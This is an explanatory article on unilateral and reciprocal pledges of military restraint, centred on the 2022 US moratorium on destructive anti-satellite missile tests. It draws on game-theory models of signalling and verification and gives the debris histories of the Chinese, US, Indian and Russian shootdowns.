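# Unilateral and Reciprocal Pledges of Military Restraint: Whether They Spread, Bind or Fade

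## What a pledge of military restraint is

On 18 April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests, in which a missile fired from land, sea or air destroys a satellite and leaves debris in orbit. The commitment took effect that day, according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Ongoing Work to Establish Norms* (2022), and Harris called on all nations to join it.

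Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Those words appear in both governments' separate accounts, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

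Nobody signed a treaty on either occasion, and no government appointed anyone to check that the others kept their word. Both are declaratory pledges, meaning public statements by a government, made without a treaty, that it will refrain from a military act. The Lima wording is looser because it affirms a need without promising to do or not do anything. Governments have made similar pledges about nuclear tests, biological weapons and the first use of nuclear weapons, usually hoping that rivals would follow.

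### Unilateral pledges, reciprocal pledges and moratoria

A unilateral pledge does not depend on what any other state does. Harris asked other countries to join, but she did not make American restraint conditional on their answer. *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing from the Secure World Foundation, a US organisation that studies space security, counts 37 other countries that have made the same commitment. Those pledges can be unilateral too, because the term refers to the absence of a condition, however many states make the promise.

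Reciprocal pledges are separate but matching pledges that two or more states make, each expecting the others to do the same. The Lima statement fits this description. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before and referred them to the readout. Each government writes its own readout, or summary, of a meeting, so there were two texts and no joint document.

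Governments that write their own pledges also choose the exceptions. On 5 and 6 April 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) issued separate statements promising not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members. The International Court of Justice (1996) reviewed these statements in an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. All of the governments except China had made an exception for an attack by a non-nuclear state acting in alliance with a nuclear one. The five pledges look similar, but this difference matters to a non-nuclear state with a nuclear ally.

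A moratorium is a pledge to suspend an activity, either for a fixed time or until further notice. Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, uses the word for the American anti-satellite pledge, and it has remained in use. It fits only in the "until further notice" sense, because Harris gave no end date and said of the tests, "we will not conduct them".

### How a pledge differs from a treaty and from a code

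The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which sets out the general law on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". The agreement can have any title and can consist of two related documents. Having two Lima readouts therefore doesn't prevent them from being a treaty, but they show no sign that either government meant to put the matter under international law.

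Three features of treaties matter for the comparison. The first is that a state takes on a treaty's obligations only by consenting to them, through signature, an exchange of documents, ratification or another method the parties have agreed on. Ratification is the formal act by which a state confirms to the others that it accepts the obligations. In many countries the legislature has to approve first, which in the United States requires two thirds of the Senate.

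Another is what happens on a breach. If one party to a two-sided treaty seriously violates it, the other may suspend or end it.

The last is withdrawal. A party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Convention by default bars a party from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

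A pledge normally has none of these mechanisms. The government making it chooses the wording by itself, and if it breaks the pledge, no partner gains a right to respond in a set way. A pledge can be legally binding, as when the International Court of Justice held France to its 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, but that case is unusual, and most pledges are political rather than legal commitments.

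A negotiated non-binding code falls between the two. Several governments bargain over a common text, as they would for a treaty, but adopt it without making it law. One example is the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil activity in space that 18 countries had joined when Harris spoke. A code takes longer than a pledge because the parties have to agree on wording, but it gives them a single text, and each knows what the others think they have accepted.

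The meaning of "arms control" is less settled. The EUNPDC, a European network of research institutes on non-proliferation, teaches that arms control can take the form of negotiated treaties or of unilateral, non-binding political commitments. Lonergan (2026) uses a narrower definition in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, which discusses new US–Chinese talks on AI. She argues that measures are not arms control if they restrain neither side and have no enforcement or verification (ways for outsiders to tell whether a state is keeping its word). She classes them instead as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. A declaratory pledge is hard to place in her scheme because, unlike a hotline, it purports to restrain, but it has no enforcement behind it.

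### What a General Assembly resolution does

Pledges often go through the United Nations General Assembly, which may discuss and recommend under Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the UN Charter, though people easily mistake its votes for commitments. Other bodies, chiefly the Security Council, hold the power to compel, as the UNU-CPR's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) explains. All 193 UN members have one vote each in the Assembly, and a recommendation on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority, as the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* sets out.

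The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), resolution 77/41, calls on all states "to commit not to conduct" such tests. A state that votes yes supports that request but does not make the pledge by voting. If it conducted such a test the following week, it would look absurd, but it would not have broken a promise. Voting no means declining to back the request, for whatever reason, and does not announce a plan to test.

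This is why far more states voted for the resolution than have made the pledge. The resolution passed by 155 to 9 with 9 abstentions, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, while the Secure World Foundation counts 38 pledging states, including the United States. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) is a study of this gap. SpaceNews reported one explanation from a South Korean official, who said that governments that voted yes needed time to review the domestic effects of a commitment. That is believable for some of them, and it confirms that those governments see the pledge as a separate act from the vote, one that requires review first.

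Resolutions can still affect the law over time by helping to establish customary international law. This consists of rules that grow out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it (lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*). In its 1996 opinion the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions, though not binding, can sometimes be evidence of such a rule, depending on their content and how the Assembly adopted them. The Court found that a long series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal, starting in 1961, did not establish a customary rule, partly because several had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions.

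Resolution 77/41 had few opponents, so it does better by that measure, but its wording is hard to read as a statement that the law already forbids these tests. The Assembly asked states to commit not to conduct them, called the commitment an "initial measure", and spoke of further moratoriums that "could contribute to legally binding instruments".

### Why governments choose pledges

The most obvious reason is speed. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile on 15 November 2021. In December, Harris told the National Security Council staff to develop proposals on space norms with the Pentagon and the State Department, and the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) presented the pledge as the first result. The pledge came about five months after the Russian test and did not require a Senate vote.

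No rival had to agree to it either, which mattered a lot in space. Kimball notes that efforts to start talks on keeping space peaceful had long been stuck, partly because of Washington. It had been wary of binding limits on anti-satellite weapons because they might also restrict missile defence. This was a practical worry, since in 2008 the United States had used a modified missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failed intelligence satellite. A pledge let the US government give up only destructive testing, without restricting the interceptors. The pledge does not cover possessing anti-satellite weapons or using them in a war. France welcomed the American move three days later and said it would keep pressing for a legally binding ban.

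The state of arms control also pushes governments towards pledges. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes key arms control agreements as collapsing and existing processes as stagnant across several domains. When no treaty is available, a government that wants some restraint has few other options.

A government can drop a pledge whenever it likes, without giving notice or reasons, which makes the pledge easier to give. Defence ministries that would fight a permanent ban may accept a promise they can take back if the threat changes. But rivals also know that the government can withdraw, so they can infer less about its intentions from the pledge. A state that planned to test a missile in three years could make the pledge today in the same words as a sincere state, enjoy the credit, and drop it once the missile was ready.

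The contrast is limited, since states leave treaties too. But leaving a treaty properly involves a formal process that takes time, so the other parties know it is happening and usually have months to react. When a state abandons a pledge, others may find out only after it has done what it promised not to do.

### Three questions to ask of any pledge

**Did it spread?** A pledge spreads when other states adopt it. Adoptions should be counted separately for states that are able to do what the pledge forbids and states that are not. Four countries have shown that they can destroy a satellite with a missile: the United States, Russia, China and India. A pledge by a country without such a missile does not stop tests of any existing weapon, though it may add to the pressure on others or close off a future programme. In the 2022 vote, none of the three capable states other than the United States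 voted in favour. SpacePolicyOnline lists China and Russia among the nine votes against and India among the nine abstentions.

A pledge binds a state if it makes the state act differently from how it otherwise would. It can do this through law, through the political damage of breaking one's word, or through the expectations that build up once allies and officials start planning around the promise. Restraint after a pledge isn't enough to show that the pledge was binding, because the state might have held back anyway. For example, the Secure World Foundation praised the American pledge not to test anti-satellite weapons for putting into words "what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008" (SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, 2022). If that is right, the United States had already gone fourteen years without a test when it made the pledge.

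The comparison is also harder because tests are rare. Kimball lists five satellites destroyed by missiles from the ground, a ship or an aircraft between 1985 and 2021, or about one every seven years. If tests came at random at that rate, a five-year period would have none about half the time. A few years without a test after 2022 would therefore be very weak evidence that the pledge was working. Better evidence would be a government cancelling a planned test, a change in budgets or military orders, or a state with a clear motive to test holding back and giving the pledge as its reason.

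The International Court of Justice faced the same problem on a larger scale. Some states argued that the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 showed a belief that using them was illegal. Others replied that the circumstances that might justify using them had never arisen. The Court declined to infer a legal rule from the record of non-use.

All of this assumes that outsiders can see the conduct. They can detect anti-satellite tests, and by April 2022 a US military tracking unit had identified more than 1,600 pieces of debris from the Russian test. People outside a nuclear command have no comparable way to observe who, or what, decides to launch.

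**Did it fade?** A pledge fades when it loses force, most visibly through open withdrawal. A government can also vote at the UN against a text that asks for what it promised, or keep the pledge's wording but change what it covers. After Xi met President Donald Trump in September 2026, the Chinese readout included the line that "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of the 2024 Lima statement. The new line is broader and vaguer, so it could either renew the specific promise made in 2024 or start to replace it.

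A government's silence about a pledge is the hardest sign to interpret. The White House page with the 2022 pledge is now in an archive, under a notice calling it historical material "frozen in time". Archiving is routine after a change of president and does not withdraw the pledge, but it means the page is not evidence of current policy. To learn the current policy, one has to check whether officials still repeat the pledge when they would naturally do so, such as at a summit or in the yearly UN debates on disarmament.

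## How one state's restraint could lead a rival to follow

A rival has no duty to answer a pledge of restraint with its own. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, offered the best-known explanation of why it might do so in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He started from the arms race, in which each side watched the other closely and copied what it did, and reasoned that a rival might respond to peaceful moves in kind, as it could to hostile ones. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a campus meeting that this readiness to respond was a reason for optimism.

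### Osgood's small steps

Osgood called his strategy graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. The government that goes first announces a small step and says it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. It invites the rival to reciprocate, without specifying how, and takes the step on the announced date whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the government's next one can be larger and riskier. If the rival does nothing, the government keeps taking steps of about the same risk for a considerable time.

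The state that moves first keeps enough force to be safe throughout. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, set out ten rules, and the first is that no step may reduce a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The second applies the same idea to conventional attack. He also wanted governments to vary the field and the region from one step to the next, so that no single part of their defences grew weak, and to choose steps that outsiders could verify. The invitation to reciprocate must not sound like a demand, because a demand implies a threat. Osgood expected that voluntarily reciprocating would change the rival's attitude more than anything the first government did.

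Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, sketch a possible first step. The United States would take 50 warheads off missiles that a then pending treaty was due to eliminate, say that more removals would follow, do the work in view of Russian satellites, and ask Russia to do something similar.

Osgood thought his strategy, GRIT, had received one real trial, which began when President Kennedy suspended atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. That is a generous reading, because the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had only recently heard of GRIT. The theory may describe what happened in 1963 without having guided it.

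Another objection is that nothing in GRIT keeps a rival trustworthy as the steps get larger and the stakes rise. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist on nuclear arms control, cites this objection, though she favours reviving GRIT between Washington and Moscow. A state may match five small steps only so that it can exploit a larger sixth one.

### Restraint that lasts only while the rival matches it

The economist Thomas Schelling recommended something similar but relied much less on attitudes changing. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that enemies can share an interest in avoiding certain acts while distrusting each other completely. One government can hold back "and dare the other side to do likewise", continuing for as long as the rival does the same. Each side keeps to the restraint because it expects the other to resume if it does,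 and Schelling thought that signed agreements depend mainly on the same expectation. He therefore counted the American and Soviet pause in nuclear testing, then under way without any treaty, as arms control.

Without a written agreement, both sides have to recognise the same limit. Schelling concluded that the limit must be simple, and preferably all-or-nothing. Two governments that each stop all nuclear tests can see that they are doing the same thing. If each instead chooses which sizes, altitudes and locations to permit, their choices are unlikely to match, and they will argue over every test near the limits. A simple rule may suit one side better than the other, but Schelling thought this might be part of its appeal, since neither side had designed the rule to suit itself.

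Political scientists call this kind of exchange tacit bargaining. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define it as an attempt to change another state's policy through one's own behaviour, with little or no diplomatic exchange. They simulated an arms race against several kinds of opponent. One copied the other side's last move, and another kept building whatever happened. A third, a cautious reciprocator, answered a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Suppose both states have been adding ten missiles a year and one cuts its increase to six. The cautious rival cuts its own increase by half as much, to eight. The first state, which was hoping for six, could easily take eight as a refusal. The simulation also assumed that the rivals' perceptions were biased, and Downs and Rocke noted that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible.

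Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two alternatives. In tit-for-tat, a state takes one cooperative step and then copies whatever the rival does. In conditional reciprocity, it offers to take a specific step if the rival takes one too. They report that quantitative studies found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat, because a single gesture with no request attached usually did not overcome the rival's bureaucratic inertia.

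But they judge that conditional reciprocity worked best between Washington and Moscow, which counts against the idea that an unconditional pledge will spread by example. In most of the successful cases the two sides had also talked beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the restraint or the talks led to the success.

### Two games with numbers

Whether restraint can last depends on what each state wants most. Suppose two states each choose whether to test a weapon, and each gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes it prefers.

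| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both test | 1 | 2 |
| It tests alone | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by testing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival tests. Both therefore test and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. James Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) lists arms levels among the issues that scholars have treated as having this structure. If the states meet only once, a promise to hold back makes no difference, since each would do better by breaking it.

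Repetition changes the answer. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. Both hold back until one tests, after which the other tests forever. A state that always holds back gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A state that tests now gets 4 this year and then 1 in every later year, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when

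3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3.

A government could therefore hold back even if it cared about next year only a third as much as this year. But the calculation assumes that the rival detects a test immediately. If the cheater can hide for one extra year, it gets the payoff of 4 twice, and the required value of *d* rises to about 0.58. If the rival never finds out, no value of *d* is high enough to deter cheating. The threat is also harsh, because one misread event would end restraint permanently.

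Repetition also does not guarantee that restraint will begin. Two states that expect each other to keep testing forever have no reason to stop, however much they care about the future. Short time horizons make restraint even less likely to begin. Bunn and Holloway cite work by Downs and Rocke, which found that officials who wanted quick results were less likely to take a first step when unsure how the rival would respond.

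In an assurance game, each state likes mutual restraint best and tests only because it fears holding back alone. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, testing alone at 3, both testing at 2 and holding back alone at 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and testing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as testing when *p* is at least 2/3. Two states that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up testing if each puts the other's chance of holding back at only 60%.

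Downs and Rocke point out that many different games can produce an arms race. One can arise whenever each side would rather escalate together than cut back alone, as in both columns of the table. A state therefore can't tell from a rival's weapons building whether the rival is greedy or frightened.

### What a pledge adds to a rival's belief

A state in the assurance game is unsure whether its rival is sincere and will hold back, or insincere and will test. The state initially puts the probability that its rival is sincere at 0.4, below the 2/3 needed for it to hold back, so it tests. Then the rival makes a pledge.

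Suppose that 40 of 100 such rivals are sincere and 60 are insincere. If the pledge requires little sacrifice, perhaps 90% of the sincere rivals and 60% of the insincere ones make it, which gives 36 pledgers of each kind. Seeing a pledge therefore raises the state's estimate of the chance that its rival is sincere from 40% to 50%, and the state still tests.

If the pledge requires enough sacrifice that only 10% of insincere states would make it, there are still 36 sincere pledgers but only 6 insincere ones. The observing state's belief that a pledger is sincere then rises to 36/42, or about 0.86, which is now high enough for it to hold back.

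The pledge's effect depends on the ratio between the two rates. Raising the rival's belief from 0.4 to 2/3 requires sincere states to be at least three times as likely as insincere ones to make the pledge. If the belief starts at 0.1, the same hard-to-fake pledge raises it only to 0.5, so a pledge that would persuade a wary neighbour to follow may not persuade a bitter enemy. Repeating an easy-to-make pledge doesn't help much either, because a state willing to bluff once will usually bluff again in the same words.

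A costly signal is one that a state with hostile plans would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can tie hands, by arranging to suffer a penalty later if the commitment fails, or sink costs, by accepting a loss now, for instance by mobilising troops.

Suppose a state pledges restraint to persuade a rival to hold back. A sincere state has the payoffs of an assurance game, and an insincere one has those of a prisoner's dilemma, in the same units. If the rival holds back, the sincere state gains 2 by moving from mutual testing (2) to mutual restraint (4), while the insincere state gains 3 by moving from mutual testing (1) to testing alone (4). An upfront sacrifice therefore fails to show which kind of state is making the pledge, because the insincere state would give up more to be believed.

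A penalty of 2 for testing after a pledge works much better. It doesn't affect a sincere state, which never tests. It cuts an insincere state's reward for testing alone from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. Even a state that pledged in bad faith then does better by keeping its pledge, as long as its rival also refrains from testing.

Sinking costs can still reassure if the cost is a risk that only a sincere state would accept. The main result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is similar. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Disbanding the units needed for a surprise attack is a better signal than spending the same money on a monument to peace, because a state planning to attack would lose more by giving up the units. Schelling made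 a related suggestion that the United States could strengthen the tacit understanding against using nuclear weapons in limited wars by becoming better able to fight such wars without them.

A large cut isn't enough on its own to persuade a rival to follow. Between 1953 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men. Bunn and Holloway recount that the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, arguing that economic conditions had forced them on Moscow and that they meant little in the nuclear age. It thought, in effect, that even a hostile Soviet Union would have made them. Khrushchev also boasted about his missiles while making the cuts, which probably made them less convincing. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a much smaller cut, of 500,000, yet Bunn and Holloway give it a key part in ending the Cold War. It came a year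 after a major arms treaty, when American suspicion had already fallen.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) observe that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other. There is more on how they show resolve. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected judgements of a leader's resolve. The result is encouraging for the general theory, but convincing a rival that a leader is ready to fight is a different problem from convincing it that the leader is harmless.

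### Whether voters punish a broken promise of restraint

A pledge ties a leader's hands only if someone will punish the leader for breaking it. In much of the theory, the leader's own public does this, and the political damage from saying one thing and doing another is called an audience cost. Research on audience costs has mostly dealt with leaders who threaten force and then back down. A leader who breaks a pledge of restraint does the reverse, promising not to act and then acting.

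*Backing Out Or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) cites two American presidents who later went to war. Abraham Lincoln had pledged in his first inaugural address not to invade the South, and Woodrow Wilson had campaigned in 1916 on having kept the country out of war.

Levy and colleagues ran a survey experiment to find out whether the public objects to such reversals. They compared reactions to a president who threatened to intervene in a foreign conflict and then stayed out with reactions to one who promised to stay out and then went in. The president lost support in both cases, but lost more for abandoning the threat.

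*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs? (2022)* repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and reproduced only half of the result. Respondents again punished the president who dropped a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had been consistent.

Because one result is positive and the other is null, the safest reading is that the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is small and may not exist. It could be even smaller for weapons tests, which affect voters' lives less than a war does. A government that wants its pledge to count as a costly signal probably needs something else to make the pledge harder to break, such as allies who would object or a law that the legislature would have to repeal.

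### How a pledge could spread beyond two rivals

The games have two players, but most recent pledges are made to the whole world. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink explain how a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, can spread among many states. At first a few committed people and governments, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others. Most of these efforts fail. If enough states join, the norm reaches a tipping point and then a cascade, in which governments adopt it because they want legitimacy and esteem or don't want to be left out. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

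Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. They add that some states matter more than others, and call a state critical if its absence would defeat the norm's purpose. Countries that made landmines were critical to a landmine ban, unlike countries that had none. By this measure, the anti-satellite pledge has not reached its tipping point, because the 38 states behind it are about a fifth of the UN's members and only one of them has carried out the kind of test the pledge rules out.

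The one-third figure is based on a handful of cases, including women's suffrage and landmines, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The theory is also better at explaining why states adopt a norm than whether they obey it. A government that joins to look respectable has more reason to announce its restraint than to change its military plans.

### Exploitation, cheap promises and the cost of being watched

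Sceptics of arms control think this approach misjudges the rival. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its adversaries want to overturn it, and that these opposed aims rule out meaningful arms control. In game theory terms, the adversary is in Deadlock, meaning that it prefers mutual testing to mutual restraint. No pledge would lead such a state to follow, however much the pledging state gave up.

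If a rival is in Deadlock, that conclusion is right. But two hostile states aren't necessarily in Deadlock over every act. Schelling argued in 1960 that both superpowers could lose from the same development, such as a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first. A state can test whether its rival is in Deadlock over a particular act by taking a step of restraint small enough that being wrong does little harm.

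In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed a much bolder test, which Downs and Rocke cite. The United States would build a force of 400 small missiles. Meanwhile it would temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action by sending submarines to the Antarctic, burying missile silos under 20 metres of earth and mothballing bombers. It would then give the Soviet Union six weeks to follow. If the Soviets did, the arrangement would become permanent.

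A more practical complaint is that democracies keep up their restraint for too long. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, holds that the United States tends to go on observing the spirit of agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is a serious problem for Osgood, whose rules tell a government to continue even if its rival doesn't respond, because a pledge without conditions sets no date or event at which to reconsider. It is less of a problem for Schelling's version, in which restraint lapses if the rival fails to match it.

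States may also promise to give up only what they would not miss. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that governments have found it "relatively easy to disavow" an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. If no general wants such a system, giving it up is weak evidence of a state's intentions.

A pledge that gives up little can still have some value. In the earlier example, such a pledge raised the rival's belief from 0.4 to 0.5, which was below the threshold. Had the rival started at 0.6, the same pledge would have raised its belief to about 0.69, just over the threshold. An act that nobody wants today may also become tempting later, and an old promise could make it more embarrassing. Neither point shows that such a pledge changes what its maker does now.

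The hardest objection concerns verification. Repeated play supports restraint only if states can see each other's conduct, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that better monitoring often undermines the restraint it is meant to support. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may arm secretly while another tries to catch it. A deal deters cheating only if

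*d*[*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)]*R* ≥ *dsG* − *k*.

As before, *d* is the weight on the future. *s* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from arming successfully compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheater's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain.

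In a hypothetical case with *d* = 0.8, *s* = 0.25, *R* = 1, *G* = 3 and *k* = 0.1, the monitor must have at least a 50% chance of detecting the attempt. If the state under inspection can safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance, there is no deal, even though both sides would gain from one. If *G* falls to 2 because the forbidden weapon matters less, a chance of about 17% is enough.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its programmes, because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

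As the warships suggest, part of the answer is to pledge restraint on acts that rivals can see from outside, such as anti-satellite tests. Osgood's rule on verification recommends this, and it means nobody has to admit an inspector. A promise about who decides to use nuclear weapons could not be checked this way, because verifying it would mean examining the computers, communications and procedures that a nuclear state most needs to hide from an attacker.

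## The 2022 US pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests and who joined it

A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track, sometimes for decades. Four shootdowns between 2007 and 2021 made this debris a diplomatic issue and led to the American pledge.

### Four shootdowns and what they left in orbit

On 11 January 2007 China hit one of its own ageing weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of 865 kilometres. The Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports 3,536 pieces of debris wider than 10 centimetres. More than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to a Secure World Foundation briefing.

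The United States followed on 20 February 2008, when a Navy cruiser fired a missile-defence interceptor at a failed American reconnaissance satellite about 250 kilometres up. Officials said they wanted to stop the satellite's tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground. The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) counts 174 tracked pieces of debris. Although the satellite was in a very low orbit, CelesTrak's *USA 193 Post-Shootdown Analysis* (2008) found debris on paths that climbed as high as 2,689 kilometres.

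India destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 300 kilometres on 27 March 2019. An attempt in February had failed when the missile broke down thirty seconds into its flight, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Indian DA-ASAT Testing* (2023). The head of India's defence research agency said the debris "should be dying down within 45 days", according to CSIS's *India Conducts Successful ASAT Test* (2019).

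That was too optimistic. Main Engine Cut Off's *Mission Shakti, 9 Months Later* (2019) reports that, of 125 larger pieces followed by the satellite tracker Marco Langbroek, more than 70% were still in orbit after 45 days. After nine months 18 remained, half of them on orbits that rose above 1,000 kilometres. But the Indian officials were right that the debris would not last long compared with debris from the Chinese test. Panda and Silverstein's *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (2022) reports that one trackable piece was left in April 2022.

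On 15 November 2021 Russia used a Nudol missile to destroy Cosmos 1408, a dead military satellite, at an altitude of about 470 kilometres. The Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) counts more than 1,800 tracked pieces of debris, of which about 67 remained in orbit in February 2024. U.S. Space Command expected hundreds of thousands of smaller pieces as well (*Russian direct-ascent anti-satellite missile test creates significant, long-lasting space debris*, 2021). The Independent reported that the debris put Russia's own astronauts at greater risk, along with the Americans on the International Space Station and the crew of China's Tiangong station. The International Space Station had to move to avoid a piece in June 2022.

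Altitude explains most of the difference in how long the debris lasted. Traces of air slow objects in low orbits until they fall and burn up, but at 865 kilometres there is so little air that this can take decades. A collision can throw fragments far above the satellite, but they usually drop back to near the height of the collision on every orbit, where the air slows them. This is why almost all the Indian debris came down within three years, even though some had climbed above 1,000 kilometres.

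By early 2026, trackers had catalogued 6,904 pieces of debris from all anti-satellite tests by the four countries, and 2,773 were still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). Most of the remaining pieces must come from China's 2007 test.

Nobody can yet clear this debris away, and it threatens every satellite whose path it crosses, including those of the country that made it. More than 80 countries have satellites in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Breaking the Impasse Over Security in Space*. Even a ball of aluminium one centimetre across, weighing about 1.4 grams, can do serious damage. At 10 kilometres per second, a typical collision speed in low orbit, it carries about 70,000 joules, as much as a 1.5-tonne car moving at 35 kilometres per hour. Pieces of that size are mostly too small to track, so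 operators can't steer around them.

NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025) attributes more than half of all catalogued debris fragments to accidental explosions, for example of old rocket stages. But a single missile test can also add a lot of debris. NASA found that the Chinese test and one accidental collision in 2009 together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 kilometres.

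### What the United States promised

In a White House fact sheet of 18 April 2022, the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The promise covers only testing, and only tests that are destructive and use direct-ascent missiles against satellites.

The word *destructive* limits the pledge to tests that break up a satellite. A missile can also be tested by flying it close to a satellite without hitting it, or by aiming it at an empty point in space. The United States ran many such tests in the 1960s. Its Program 437 missile was designed to carry a nuclear warhead that could destroy a satellite from about eight kilometres away, so a test succeeded if the missile passed within that distance of an old rocket stage or a piece of debris. Panda and Silverstein point out that the United States can still test against simulated targets,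 and that Russia had tested its Nudol missile this way until November 2021. Only one of Russia's eleven known or suspected Nudol tests destroyed anything in orbit, and only one of more than a dozen Chinese tests since 2005 did.

A *direct-ascent* weapon flies straight up to its target without going into orbit, while a co-orbital weapon goes into orbit first and then manoeuvres towards the target. The Soviet Union tested a co-orbital weapon that passed close to a satellite and exploded, throwing out shrapnel with an effective range of 50 metres. Those tests left nearly 900 pieces of debris, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-Orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The US pledge covers only direct-ascent tests, so the United States could carry out the same co-orbital tests, and leave similar debris in the same orbits, without breaking it.

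The pledge covers testing but not development or wartime use, as the Secure World Foundation, which supports it, acknowledges. It may also not cover a shootdown like the one in 2008, which Washington presented as a safety measure, because a future government could argue that a similar operation was not a test.

| Act | Does the US pledge rule it out? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a satellite with a missile in a test | Yes | Russia, 2021 |
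| Sending a missile close to a satellite | No | US Program 437, 1964–1970 |
| Firing at an imaginary satellite | No | US Nike Zeus missile, 1960s |
| Hitting a ballistic missile in space | No | China, 2010 |
| Developing and deploying anti-satellite missiles | No | China, after 2007 |
| Placing a weapon in orbit, or testing it there | No | Soviet Union, from 1963 |
| Jamming satellite signals | No | Russia, in the war in Ukraine |
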